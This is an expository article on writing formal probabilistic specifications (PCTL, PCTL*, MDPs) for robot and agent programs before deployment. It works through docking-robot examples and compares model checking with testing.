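# Formal specification of properties for probabilistic agent programs before deployment

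## What is a probabilistic agent program, and what does verifying one mean?

An agent program chooses what a robot or a software agent does next. It repeatedly takes in readings, picks an action and sends the command. Programmers write agent programs in ordinary languages and in a few special ones, such as Golog, which lets the programmer build complex actions out of simple ones and leave some choices open. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* mentions a banking agent in Golog that ran in simulation and a mail-delivery program that ran on two different robot platforms.

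An agent program is probabilistic when the outcomes of its actions or the readings of its sensors are uncertain. Physical robots normally face this uncertainty, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) attributes to noisy sensor measurements, motors that carry out commands imperfectly, and surroundings that change in ways no designer can model exactly.

Suppose a mail robot is programmed to roll down an office corridor to the third door and drop a letter in the tray there. Its wheels slip on the carpet, and it stops short. It counts doors with a camera to check where it is, but someone is standing in front of one, so it miscounts and puts the letter in the wrong tray. The code has no bug in the usual sense, and it may deliver the same letter correctly tomorrow. Whether the program delivers the mail therefore has a yes-or-no answer only if we specify how often it must succeed,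 such as at least 95 times in 100.

*Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018) describes a compact way to represent the slipping wheels in Golog. The basic action move(x, y) takes two arguments, the distance x that the agent requests and the distance y that it actually covers. The agent's instruction is only Move(x), which leaves y open because the agent does not control it. Someone must then specify how likely each value of y is.

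*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes a long-term project that put mobile robots like this one into offices and care homes, with probabilistic verification running inside the control software. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argues that repeated trials, real or simulated, are not enough to give confidence in an autonomous robot. Formal verification instead starts from a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, called a model.

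### Traces, chains, choices and observations

A trace is one possible run of the system, written as a sequence of states. For example, the mail robot might leave its dock, reach the third door, drop the letter and dock again. Each state has its atomic propositions, the basic yes-or-no facts that hold in it, such as "docked" or "carrying a letter". Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats a trace as the sequence of these sets of facts. The sequence is usually infinite, because a system that keeps reacting to its surroundings has no natural last step. Each trace is fixed, so the uncertainty is about which of many traces will happen.

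A Markov chain is a model in which each state fixes the probabilities of the next state. If the robot is between two doors and its program always moves it forward, the chain might give probability 0.9 to reaching the next door and 0.1 to staying put. These probabilities depend only on the current state, so anything that affects them has to be part of the state. If a low battery makes the wheels slip more, the state must include the battery level. A Markov chain can represent any uncertainty with known probabilities, such as slipping wheels, failing parts or people who step into the corridor at a known rate, but it cannot represent a decision.

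A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain by allowing several actions in each state, with the probabilities of the next state depending on the action chosen. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. In one cell the robot can choose east or southeast, and if it tries to go east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. Formally, an MDP has a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a labelling of states with atomic propositions, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a. A Markov chain is an MDP with one available action per state.

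Besides the robot's own decisions, open choices can represent a hostile environment, the order in which parallel components take their turns, or unknown or unspecified behaviour (Hawes and Parker, 2016, *Task Scheduling and Execution for Long-Term Autonomy*). This is useful when there are no data. For example, if nobody has measured how often the cleaners block the corridor, the modeller can leave "blocked or not" as an open choice and ask for a guarantee that holds either way.

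A policy is a rule that settles every choice the program or model leaves open. For the grid robot, a policy could assign a direction to each of the six cells, such as east in one and south in another. That policy is memoryless because it depends only on the current state; other policies also depend on the history. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain with definite probabilities. An agent program that always determines the next action is therefore itself a policy. If the program leaves some choices open, as Golog allows, the result is still an MDP.

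Because different policies give different probabilities, a question about an MDP must be about either every policy or at least one. Hawes and Parker illustrate this with the statement "the probability of an error is at most 0.1". Verifying it means showing that it holds under every policy, while synthesising a controller means finding one policy under which it holds. Both kinds of question arise in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial on the verification tool Storm in which Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model a cooperative children's board game where the players race a raven to an orchard. The full game has about 22,500 states. Under the best policy the players win with probability 0.63, and across all policies the average game length ranges from 20.9 to 22.3 rounds.

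So far we have assumed that the agent knows which state it is in, but the mail robot doesn't, because it miscounts doors. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the agent sees only through observations. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' version of the grid, two of the six cells look the same to the robot, and its policy must make the same choice after any two histories that look the same. If the policy uses only the current observation and always makes the same move in those two cells, the robot has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A policy with memory does better by sending the robot east twice, which raises the chance that it is in the second of the two cells, and then south.

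POMDPs model unreliable sensors as well as chance and choice. In the simple definition, each state produces one fixed observation. The modeller can still represent a camera that miscounts at random by making the camera's reading part of the state, though this makes the model larger.

### Saying things about time

A property has to pick out the good traces from the bad ones, and for that it needs words for time. Temporal logic supplies them. Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs in 1977, and four operators do most of the work:

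- *Next* p holds at a step if p is true one step later.
- p *until* q holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every step before that.
- *Eventually* p holds if p is true now or at some later step.
- *Always* p holds if p is true now and at every later step.

People often misread "until". "Carrying the letter until delivered" is false of a robot that carries the letter forever, since the delivery has to happen. The last two operators are abbreviations. "Eventually p" means "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens. "Until" and "eventually" also have versions with a deadline, as in "docked within 20 steps".

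The order in which operators are nested changes the meaning. "Always eventually docked" means that whenever the robot leaves its dock, it later returns. "Eventually always docked" means that at some point it docks and never leaves again. A mail robot should satisfy the first property but not the second, because it has to keep leaving the dock to deliver mail.

These operators don't express probability, so a separate bound requires the model's traces that fit the description to have a total probability of at least, or at most, a given value. Hawes and Parker give the example of an airbag that must deploy within 20 milliseconds of the trigger with probability at least 0.999. Logics such as PCTL combine the description and the bound in one formula.

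### The claim and its three parts

In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) writes the general form of a verification claim as E, M ⊨ P, which means that in environment E, the thing being verified, M, satisfies property P. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the same three items as the inputs to a verifier, which outputs yes or no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a run that violates the property.

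For a probabilistic agent program, the claim to verify is that a model satisfies a property under certain assumptions. The model includes much of Wing's E, since it represents the slipping wheels and the people in the corridor as probabilities and open choices. The assumptions are the conditions outside the model that the guarantee depends on. For the mail robot, the model might be an MDP of the program and the corridor, the property "the letter reaches the right tray within ten minutes with probability at least 0.95", and the assumptions that the floor is dry and nobody has moved the dock. A verifier takes all three as given, so the verification can be correct even if any of them is wrong.

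A wrong property is easy to miss, because the check still passes. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a case in which AI coding agents wrote cryptographic software and a proof tool checked it. One routine always packed two bits into each coefficient of a message, which was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The tool accepted every proof obligation about run-time errors, and the code passed the test vectors for the smallest version. Only known-answer tests on the larger versions exposed the fault.

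If the model is wrong, even a correct calculation describes a different system from the one being deployed. Hawes and Parker warn that "results are only as good as the model", and the board game shows how much a small error can change them. Volk and colleagues allow the probability of each face of the die to differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36. The best achievable chance of winning then lies anywhere between 0.43 and 0.80, depending on how the die is biased. They note that this bias matters far more than how well the players play. A robot's slip rate is rarely known as well as the odds of a die, so a robot model could be off by more.

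The best evidence that proofs can rest on wrong assumptions comes from ordinary network software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In one system, the proven algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers communicated over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A single duplicate was enough for a client to see the reply to a message without the message itself. Two more bugs were in the specifications and three were in the verification tools. More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

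Three research prototypes are a small sample, as Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the results suggest that proof works well and that errors lie in whatever surrounds the proved part, and a robot depends on more of those surroundings than a server does. Seshia and colleagues point out that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. If the model instead allows every conceivable behaviour of the environment, the verifier reports mostly failures that could never happen. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) suggests claiming only that the system acts correctly given what it knows. Belief programs suit such claims because their tests refer to the agent's own degrees of belief.

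### Four ways to check a property

Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a model satisfies a formula. It covers every possible execution of the model, including those nobody would think to test. For a probabilistic model, it computes the probability in question as well as comparing it with the threshold. The result is only as accurate as the solver's precision allows. Storm's default precision is one in a million; when Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, the 0.63 chance of winning came out as 0.58. The main obstacle is size, because the number of states grows very quickly as the modeller adds detail.

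Deductive proof starts from a logical description of the system and derives the property from it step by step. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains that a prover shows that the description implies the property, whereas a model checker shows that the property is true of the model. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, such as every integer a program might receive, and it suits systems whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Luckcuck and colleagues' survey includes proofs for the control algorithms of surgical robots and for the navigation of a ground vehicle. Deductive proof is laborious because people often have to write much of the proof or guide the tool through it.

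Statistical model checking gives up certainty, but it scales to models far too large to check exhaustively. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) explains that the tool simulates the system a finite number of times, checks the property on each run, and uses a hypothesis test to judge whether the sample supports the claim. The result has a confidence level. For example, the tool might conclude that the property holds with probability at least 0.95, using a procedure that errs at most one time in twenty.

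*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the number of runs needed to estimate a probability to within an error δ with confidence 1 − α:

n = ⌈ (1 / 2δ²) · ln(2/α) ⌉

An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 simulation runs. An error of 0.001 takes about 1.84 million, and even that error is coarse for an airbag that may fail once in a thousand times. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) notes that rare events seldom occur in simulation and that their probability is hard to bound. A simulator also has to pick an option at every open choice, so its result holds for the policy it used but may not hold for the worst one.

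Runtime monitoring observes the real system while it runs. It needs no model, so it works even on a black box, a system that can be studied only through its runs, but it also establishes the least. A monitor observes only the beginning of one trace. In Bollig's account, it outputs true, false or "?", where "?" means that the trace so far doesn't settle whether the property holds. "Always clear of the stairs" becomes false as soon as the robot touches the stairs, but without a model no finite run can make it true. "Eventually docked" becomes true when the robot docks, and until then the output stays "?", however long the robot has been gone.

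A probability bound is even harder to check from a single run, because a success rate of 0.95 is consistent with either one lost letter or one delivered letter. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) shows that for some properties, evidence from several runs of the same system can settle what no single run can. Unlike the other three methods, a monitor can also check whether the model's assumptions hold while the system runs. Seshia and colleagues recommend choosing environment assumptions that the system can check efficiently as it runs. For example, the mail robot can detect that the dock is no longer where the model puts it.

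## Why must the properties be written down before anything is verified?

Suppose a robot has to reverse onto a charging dock at the edge of a raised platform. On each attempt, it docks with probability 0.60, misses but can try again with probability 0.37, or falls off the platform with probability 0.03, which ends the run. This is a Markov chain with three states (trying, docked and fallen). Does the robot dock with probability at least 0.95?

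If it may keep trying for as long as it likes, yes. Call the probability of eventually docking x. From the trying state the robot either docks at once, or misses and is back where it started, with the same chance x as before:

x = 0.60 + 0.37x, so x = 0.60 / 0.63 ≈ 0.952

The remainder, 0.03 / 0.63 or about 0.048, is the probability of a fall. The probability of missing forever is zero, because 0.37ⁿ approaches zero as n grows.

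A robot with a limited battery can't keep trying. To dock on attempt k it has to miss k − 1 times and then succeed, which has probability 0.37ᵏ⁻¹ × 0.60. Adding this up over the first n attempts gives

P(docked within n attempts) = (0.60 / 0.63) × (1 − 0.37ⁿ)

| Attempts allowed | Probability of docking | At least 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6000 | no |
| 3 | 0.9041 | no |
| 6 | 0.9499 | no |
| 7 | 0.9515 | yes |
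| no limit | 0.9524 | yes |

With six attempts, the robot's probability of docking falls short of the requirement by less than 0.0001, so it rounds to 0.95 at two decimals. The sentence could also mean something else. For example, if the robot docks ten times a day, the owner may have meant that all ten should succeed. The probability of that is 0.952¹⁰, or about 0.61, even with no limit on attempts.

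Every row of the table describes the same robot, and the arithmetic is correct in all of them. A buyer who is told the robot was "verified to dock with probability at least 0.95" therefore can't tell what was verified without knowing which row the claim refers to. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) points out that requirements in everyday language are already ambiguous and that probabilities make the ambiguity worse.

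Experts run into the same trouble even with systems that involve no probabilities. Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems, including IronFleet, a library that keeps several copies of a server in step. Its developers aimed to prove linearizability, which means roughly that the copies behave like a single server handling one request at a time. The researchers changed seven lines so that the server no longer discarded duplicate requests, and the altered version still passed verification, which they counted as a bug in the specification. The developers replied that they already knew of the gap and that linearizability, as they understood it, does not require each request to be carried out exactly once. The proof was sound under either interpretation, but users would want to know which one the developers had chosen, because a duplicate request could make a payment go through twice.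 The developers have since added a comment to the code that makes their interpretation clear.

### Why before deployment?

The usual definition of verification requires specifications to come first. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) takes this definition from a standard handbook of software engineering, which says that the products of an activity must "meet the specifications imposed on them in previous activities".

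Someone who has already seen the robot's results can pick a property that passes. The docking robot satisfies both "at least 0.90 within three attempts" and "at least 0.95 within seven", and either might be a sensible requirement. But if the engineer chose one because it passed, the check could not have failed, so it is no evidence that the robot is good enough for the job.

When verification uses trials or simulations, choosing properties afterward also raises the chance of a false pass. A test that wrongly passes a bad system at most one time in twenty keeps that error rate only for a property chosen in advance. An engineer who tests twenty independent false properties, each with a one-in-twenty chance of passing, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass.

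*After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes the same temptation in software security. When a proof fails, the organisation can repair the code or weaken the specification until the proof goes through. A weakened specification is hard to spot because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement, so the article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as strictly as changes to code. That seems right, and it allows properties written before verification to be revised later. Raising the limit from three attempts to seven may be reasonable if the battery lasts that long, but the record should show that somebody proposed and defended the change.

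A property written separately from the program also provides a second, independent statement of what the program should do. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can violate its intended property only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake, in the specification or the verifier, that hides it. Deriving the property from the finished code removes this protection. Rozier makes this point in *Specification*, an invited talk from 2016, about tools that mine specifications from existing programs. These tools are useful for some purposes, but using them makes the code its own specification.

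*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reports that formal checking found seven gaps in its workflow for charging customers. In two of them, the workflow could charge $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and mark the order as paid. The unmodified code did this when run against an emulator of the payment provider. A tool that mined its specification from such runs could have recorded the short payment as normal behaviour.

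Writing the properties down early saves money. Rozier cites estimates from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that 70% of faults enter a system in the early design phases, but only 3.5% are found before integration and testing. Removing a fault at final acceptance or in operation costs a nominal 300 to 1,000 times as much as removing it early in design. These figures come second-hand from presentation slides, so the claim that late fixes cost more is more reliable than the exact ratios. If the docking robot's designer learns early that three attempts give a success probability of only 0.904, they can add a raised lip to the drawing of the platform, whereas after deployment someone would have to visit every platform to make the change.

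The same property can also be used at several stages. In the process that Rozier recommends, engineers first check the formulas for mistakes, then use them to verify an early design, generate test cases and finally monitor the finished system. For the robot, a designer could use "docked within seven attempts" to compare two shapes of dock, a tester could use it to score a trial, and a monitor could raise an alarm after the seventh miss. A monitor can't check the 0.95 probability from a single run, but an operator can compare it with a tally over many runs.

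Luckcuck applies the idea to driverless cars. Engineers could formalise the skills human drivers must show in a driving test and verify the software against them before it goes on the road. Monitors would then check the same rules in traffic, and a car that stopped following them could lose its licence.

Reuse takes some work, however. Rozier found that the properties worth monitoring on an aircraft in flight often differ in kind from those that people write at design time. Many of the in-flight properties concern the sensors. A laser altimeter is unreliable above a certain height, for example, and a reading that shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity must be wrong.

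### The cost of writing them

Rozier calls specification arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. Her main evidence comes from designs for automated air traffic control. In one study, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs for a model checker, which then needed less than 10 hours of computing. In a later study that compared a large number of possible designs, preparing 1,620 checks took more than 1,000 person-hours, while running them took about 135 hours, an average of about five minutes each. With fault analysis included, preparation took more than 2,000 person-hours.

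These inputs included the models as well as the properties, so the figures don't show how much time went on the properties alone. Rozier also singles out the properties because engineers can hope to automate the models by synthesis, in which a tool builds a design that satisfies a given formula, but they still have to supply the formula.

According to Rozier, some critical systems never get anything a verification specialist would recognise as formal requirements, and some design teams define theirs only after testing has begun. Even when requirements exist early, a single sentence may mix how the system is built, how it should behave and why it satisfies some regulation.

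Tools can now do much of this labour, at least for ordinary software. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that writes formal specifications of system code and model-checks them largely by itself. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. *FM-Agent* (2026) has language models generate specifications and then reason through the code step by step. This method found 339 bugs in one compiler, while a reduced version that only asked a model whether the code met its specification found 57. Both results are counts of bugs, so they can't be compared directly with Rozier's hours, but they strongly suggest that writing formulas doesn't have to be slow.

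The tools can't supply the intended behavior. Whether the robot should get three attempts or seven depends on its battery, who is waiting for it and how bad a fall would be, and none of that is in the code.

### What aviation standards require

In aviation, written requirements are part of getting software approved. The main guidance on aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the standards body RTCA. In its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that the software meets the regulations. A developer who uses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for the software's level, which depends on how serious a failure would be, and produce evidence for each.

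The process starts from high-level requirements. George Romanski, who runs a certification company, says in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* that these should express what the software is meant to do at its boundary with the rest of the system, and need not follow the structure of the code. QRA Corp's *Aerospace Requirements Guide and Checklist* quotes the condition that they be "verifiable and consistent". The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) has separate entries for reviewing the requirements, choosing tests from them (under normal and abnormal conditions) and analysing how well the tests cover them.

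Developers must also be able to trace the links in both directions. According to the testing company Rapita Systems, every piece of source code and every test case must trace back to a requirement, and code that doesn't must be removed.

DO-178C does not require developers to write requirements as formulas. Its supplement on formal methods applies only to projects that use them, and those projects must also follow the main document. English is acceptable if it is verifiable. "Docks with probability at least 0.95" hardly is, because two competent testers could watch the same hundred runs and reach opposite verdicts. Adding "within seven attempts" would settle most of the disagreement, though not how to choose the 0.95. Mavridou and colleagues expect more probabilistic requirements because autonomous systems combine learned components with imperfect sensors and changeable surroundings.

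### What goes wrong in verified software

A property written down before verification can still be the wrong one. Fonseca and colleagues define a specification as properties together with assumptions. By that definition, 13 of the 16 bugs they report concerned the specification. Two were in the properties, and 11 were in the connecting code, which did not satisfy the assumptions made about it during verification.

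Some of the mistakes were very simple. One client program was supposed to check that a photo was present whenever the post announcing it was visible. The programmer instead asserted that the post was not empty, on a branch that ran only when that was already true, so the check could never fail. A script in the verification tools misread the output after the underlying prover crashed and reported that any program had passed, including one that asserted "false".

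For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the core protocols, whereas the researchers had found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. The difference in the protocols is still good evidence that the proofs prevented bugs there.

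Cryptographic libraries show a similar pattern, with a larger share of wrong specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries that their developers had advertised as formally verified. Nine were in code outside the proofs. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant for decompression and a wrong definition of multiplication.

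Bhargavan (2026), a developer of libcrux, one of these libraries, gave a more favourable account in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote in February that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code; the four cases are in the version of Kobeissi's paper revised in June. Bhargavan also reports that an older library, HACL*, had errors in its specifications twice in nine years, and that most of its bugs were in the small unverified pieces around the proofs.

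None of these counts gives a rate. They come from a handful of projects, and nobody knows how many bugs the searches missed.

### Testing without a written property

Testing finds many faults without any formal property. Exploratory testers try things out and follow up whatever looks odd. Red-teamers attack the system to make it fail. Benchmarks measure the share of a fixed set of tasks that the system gets right. All of this can start on the first day, on the real system, without first building a model that might be wrong.

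Simulation and automated testing can be effective. Luckcuck cites a robot whose field test produced 33 bugs, all but one of which the researchers could reproduce in a crude simulation. After their study, Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that automatically detects 13 of the study's 16 bugs.

Testing also caught what a proof had missed in a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) reports that another AI agent tested the program on over 105 million malformed or random inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. The agent did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, and a serious memory error in the software that all Lean programs run on.

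Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list post about the Fonseca study, argues that verified software should be compared with software checked by other techniques, to see which technique gives the most reliable result for the same resources. This is a fair objection, and the study wasn't designed to answer it. For a new robot and a small budget, a week of trying to break the robot may well be a better use of the money than formal verification.

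A failure found this way is also conclusive. A single fall from the platform shows that the robot can fall, even if someone has proved that a model of it cannot.

A flawless demonstration is much weaker evidence, since the docking robot has a 38% chance of getting through twenty dockings without a fall. Supporting "docks with probability at least 0.95" at 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row. The robot satisfies the property but would still fail that test about 94 times in 100. Its true probability is only 0.0024 above the threshold, and estimating it that finely by simulation would take about 325,000 runs by the usual sample-size formula. The equation for x gives the exact value in one line, provided that the three probabilities in it are right, and those usually have to come from trials too.

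The trials must also resemble the conditions the robot will work in. Red-teamers choose the worst situations they can think of, so their success rate is not an estimate of how often the robot will fail in ordinary use.

Testing also relies on properties, though less obviously. People can recognise a crash or a fall without a definition, and automated searches do best with failures like these. But someone has to decide whether docking on the fifth attempt counts as a success, and a benchmark's scoring rule is that decision written as code. Two teams with different rules could correctly report success rates of 90% and 95% for the same robot.

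Some faults can be found only by comparing a program with a specification. In *Mjolnir* (2026), AI agents searched security firmware that had 34 known bugs and found 18 in one run and 19 in another. Both runs missed ten bugs in the largest group, and most of those ten violated an external specification or conditions that the hardware must preserve across a reset. Formal checking can also find faults that heavy testing has missed. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports three bugs in production libraries that neither the standard memory checkers nor the libraries' own collections of test inputs had exposed.

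Exploration can reveal requirements nobody had thought of, which no proof can do. *After Cheap Discovery* concedes that if the designers have misjudged which parts of a system to trust, a proof will confirm the design along with the mistake. A tester who watches the docking robot for an afternoon may notice that it blocks a fire door while it lines up for another attempt. The three-state chain doesn't include the door, so no calculation on the chain could have revealed this. The developers can then extend the model and add "never stops in front of the fire door" to the specification, and every later version of the program has to satisfy it.

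## How is a requirement about probability written as a formula?

"The system answers every request within two seconds" is a hard deadline, and a single late answer violates it. A robot with slipping wheels can't guarantee that it will meet a hard deadline, and its owner usually doesn't need that guarantee. A soft deadline allows some misses but limits how likely they are. Hansson and Jonsson designed a logic for soft deadlines, and their 1994 example requires service to follow a request within two seconds with probability at least 98%.

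A requirement about probability can be written as a formula in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). PCTL builds on CTL, an older temporal logic whose formulas can require something to happen on all of a system's possible traces or on at least one. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) explains that PCTL replaces "all" and "at least one" with an operator P, which requires the probability of the matching traces to lie within given bounds.

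### The grammar of PCTL

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula φ is true or false of a state, and a path formula ψ is true or false of a trace. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, use the following grammar, to which they add an operator for costs:

```
φ ::= true | a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P⋈p [ ψ ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ
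```

The symbol ::= introduces the permitted forms, and the vertical bars separate them. The letter a stands for any atomic proposition, ⋈ for one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p for a probability, and k for a whole number of steps. X is "next" and U is "until". The forms have these meanings:

- *true* holds in every state, and a holds in the states that carry the label a.
- ¬φ holds where φ doesn't, and φ₁ ∧ φ₂ holds where both parts do.
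- P⋈p [ ψ ] holds in a state if the traces that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability that meets the bound.
- X φ and φ₁ U φ₂ hold on the same traces as in ordinary temporal logic, and φ₁ U≤k φ₂ also requires φ₂ to hold within k steps.

A path formula describes traces. It must appear inside a P operator, which turns it into a statement about a state.

F φ means "eventually φ", and G φ means "always φ". The PCTL grammar has no "not" for path formulas, so it defines "always" using the probability of the opposite event. For example, P≥0.95 [ G ¬fallen ] stands for P≤0.05 [ F fallen ].

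Since a P formula is itself a state formula, it can go inside another one. If one step of the model lasts a second, Hansson and Jonsson's example becomes

P≥1 [ G ( request → P≥0.98 [ F≤2 served ] ) ]

with the 98% applying to each request separately. A checker works from the inside out. It first finds the states from which service within two steps has probability at least 0.98, and from then on treats "this is such a state" as one more label. Then it checks that, with probability 1, the system never reaches a requesting state that lacks the label.

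Lahijanian and colleagues used nested formulas to direct a small wheeled robot through corridors made of movable foam walls. In one task, the robot had to reach a destination while avoiding unsafe regions and staying in regions from which the probability of ending up somewhere only "relatively safe" was below 0.50. The inner probability condition determines which regions are allowed, and the outer formula describes the path through them to the destination.

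### What PCTL\* adds

In PCTL, every temporal operator needs its own P. Suppose the mail robot has two letters, and the owner wants both delivered with probability at least 0.9. If drop1 and drop2 are true at the moments when the robot drops each letter in its tray, the closest simple formula in PCTL is

P≥0.9 [ F drop1 ] ∧ P≥0.9 [ F drop2 ]

This is too weak. If the two failures never happen on the same trace, each letter can arrive with probability 0.9 while both arrive with probability only 0.8.

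PCTL\*, which *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* credits to Aziz, Singhal and Balarin, lifts the restriction. Its path formulas can contain other path formulas:

```
ψ ::= φ | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ | ψ U≤k ψ
```

In PCTL\*, the owner's requirement is P≥0.9 [ F drop1 ∧ F drop2 ]. If the letters must arrive in order, it is P≥0.9 [ F (drop1 ∧ F drop2) ]. PCTL\* can also bound the probability of "always eventually docked", as in P≥0.95 [ G F docked ].

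*RoboCertProb* (Ye and Woodcock, 2024) includes CTL's two quantifiers in its version of PCTL\*, with A for all traces and E for some trace. "All traces" is stricter than "with probability 1". The docking robot ends up docked or fallen with probability 1, yet A [ F (docked ∨ fallen) ] is false, because the robot could keep missing forever, even though the probability of that trace is zero. The paper's own example is a robot that wanders along a line with a limited number of steps, which it can renew at its starting point. It runs out and gets stuck with probability 1, but not on all traces, since it could always return in time.

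Engineers type these formulas into a model checker such as PRISM, which is widely used for probabilistic models, or Storm, which accepts an extended subset of PRISM's property language. The soft deadline for docking becomes `P>=0.95 [ F<=3 "docked" ]`. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, PRISM's language covers PCTL\* and includes a "weak until", written W, which doesn't require the awaited event to happen, so "carrying W delivered" is true of a robot that carries its letter forever.

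Brackets can change the meaning of a formula in this notation. F "docked" & "charging" requires the robot to be docked and charging at the same moment, while (F "docked") & (F "charging") also holds for a robot that docks in the morning and charges somewhere else in the afternoon.

### The docking robot's requirement as formulas

On each attempt, the docking robot docks with probability 0.60, misses with 0.37 and falls with 0.03. The sentence "the robot docks with probability at least 0.95" then has several possible translations:

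| Reading | Formula | Probability | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It docks, however long it takes | P≥0.95 [ F docked ] | 0.9524 | yes |
| It docks within three attempts | P≥0.95 [ F≤3 docked ] | 0.9041 | no |
| It docks within seven attempts | P≥0.95 [ F≤7 docked ] | 0.9515 | yes |
| It never falls | P≥0.95 [ G ¬fallen ] | 0.9524 | yes |
| All ten dockings of the day succeed | P≥0.95 [ F tenth ] | 0.6139 | no |

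The bound in F≤3 counts steps of the model. It means three attempts only because each attempt in this model takes exactly one step. A formula can use only the facts that the modeller has put into the states, so the last row needs a larger model, in which the robot leaves the dock again and a counter makes "tenth" true after ten successes.

"It docks" and "it never falls" have the same probability here because the robot tries again after every miss. If it switched itself off after one miss instead, standing still would satisfy the formula with G but not the one with F, which requires the robot to dock.

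### Two manoeuvres

The robot now has a second, careful manoeuvre for docking. It takes longer to line up than the original, fast manoeuvre and succeeds less often, but it is safer. With the careful manoeuvre, the robot docks with probability 0.50, misses with probability 0.49 and falls with probability 0.01. The program chooses between the two manoeuvres for each attempt, so the model is now an MDP.

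With no limit on attempts, a robot that always uses the fast manoeuvre still docks with probability 0.952. By the same calculation, one that is always careful docks with probability 0.50/0.51 ≈ 0.980. These are the minimum and maximum over all policies, including those that switch between manoeuvres. For example, making one fast attempt before being careful forever lowers the probability from 0.980 to 0.60 + 0.37 × 0.980 ≈ 0.963. Making one careful attempt before using only fast ones raises it from 0.952 to 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.952 ≈ 0.967.

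For a limit of three attempts, we can work backwards from the last one. The best choice at each stage is the manoeuvre with the higher value in its row:

| Attempts left | Fast now, best choice afterwards | Careful now, best choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 + 0.37 × 0.60 = 0.822 | 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.60 = 0.794 |
| 3 | 0.60 + 0.37 × 0.822 = 0.904 | 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.822 = 0.903 |

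The fast manoeuvre is better at every stage, though only slightly at the start, so the highest possible probability is 0.904. The careful manoeuvre is always the worse option, and choosing it each time gives 0.50, then 0.745, then 0.865. The probability therefore ranges from 0.865 to 0.904 over all policies.

The two properties rank the programs in opposite orders. The careful program satisfies P≥0.96 [ F docked ] and the fast program doesn't, but only the fast program satisfies P≥0.90 [ F≤3 docked ]. An engineer can't say which program is better until somebody chooses the formula, and that choice depends on whether the robot's owner minds a delay more than a fall.

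Allowing a fourth attempt changes the best policy again. The robot should now be careful once and then fast, which gives 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.904 ≈ 0.943, compared with 0.935 for always fast and 0.924 for always careful. To follow the best policy, the robot has to remember how many attempts it has left. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that a policy without memory is enough to achieve the best chance of eventually reaching a target, but that path formulas in general can require finite memory.

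### Every policy or some policy?

For the robot with both manoeuvres, the probability of docking can be anything from 0.952 to 0.980, depending on the policy. The formula P≥0.97 [ F docked ] therefore has no truth value until someone specifies which policies count.

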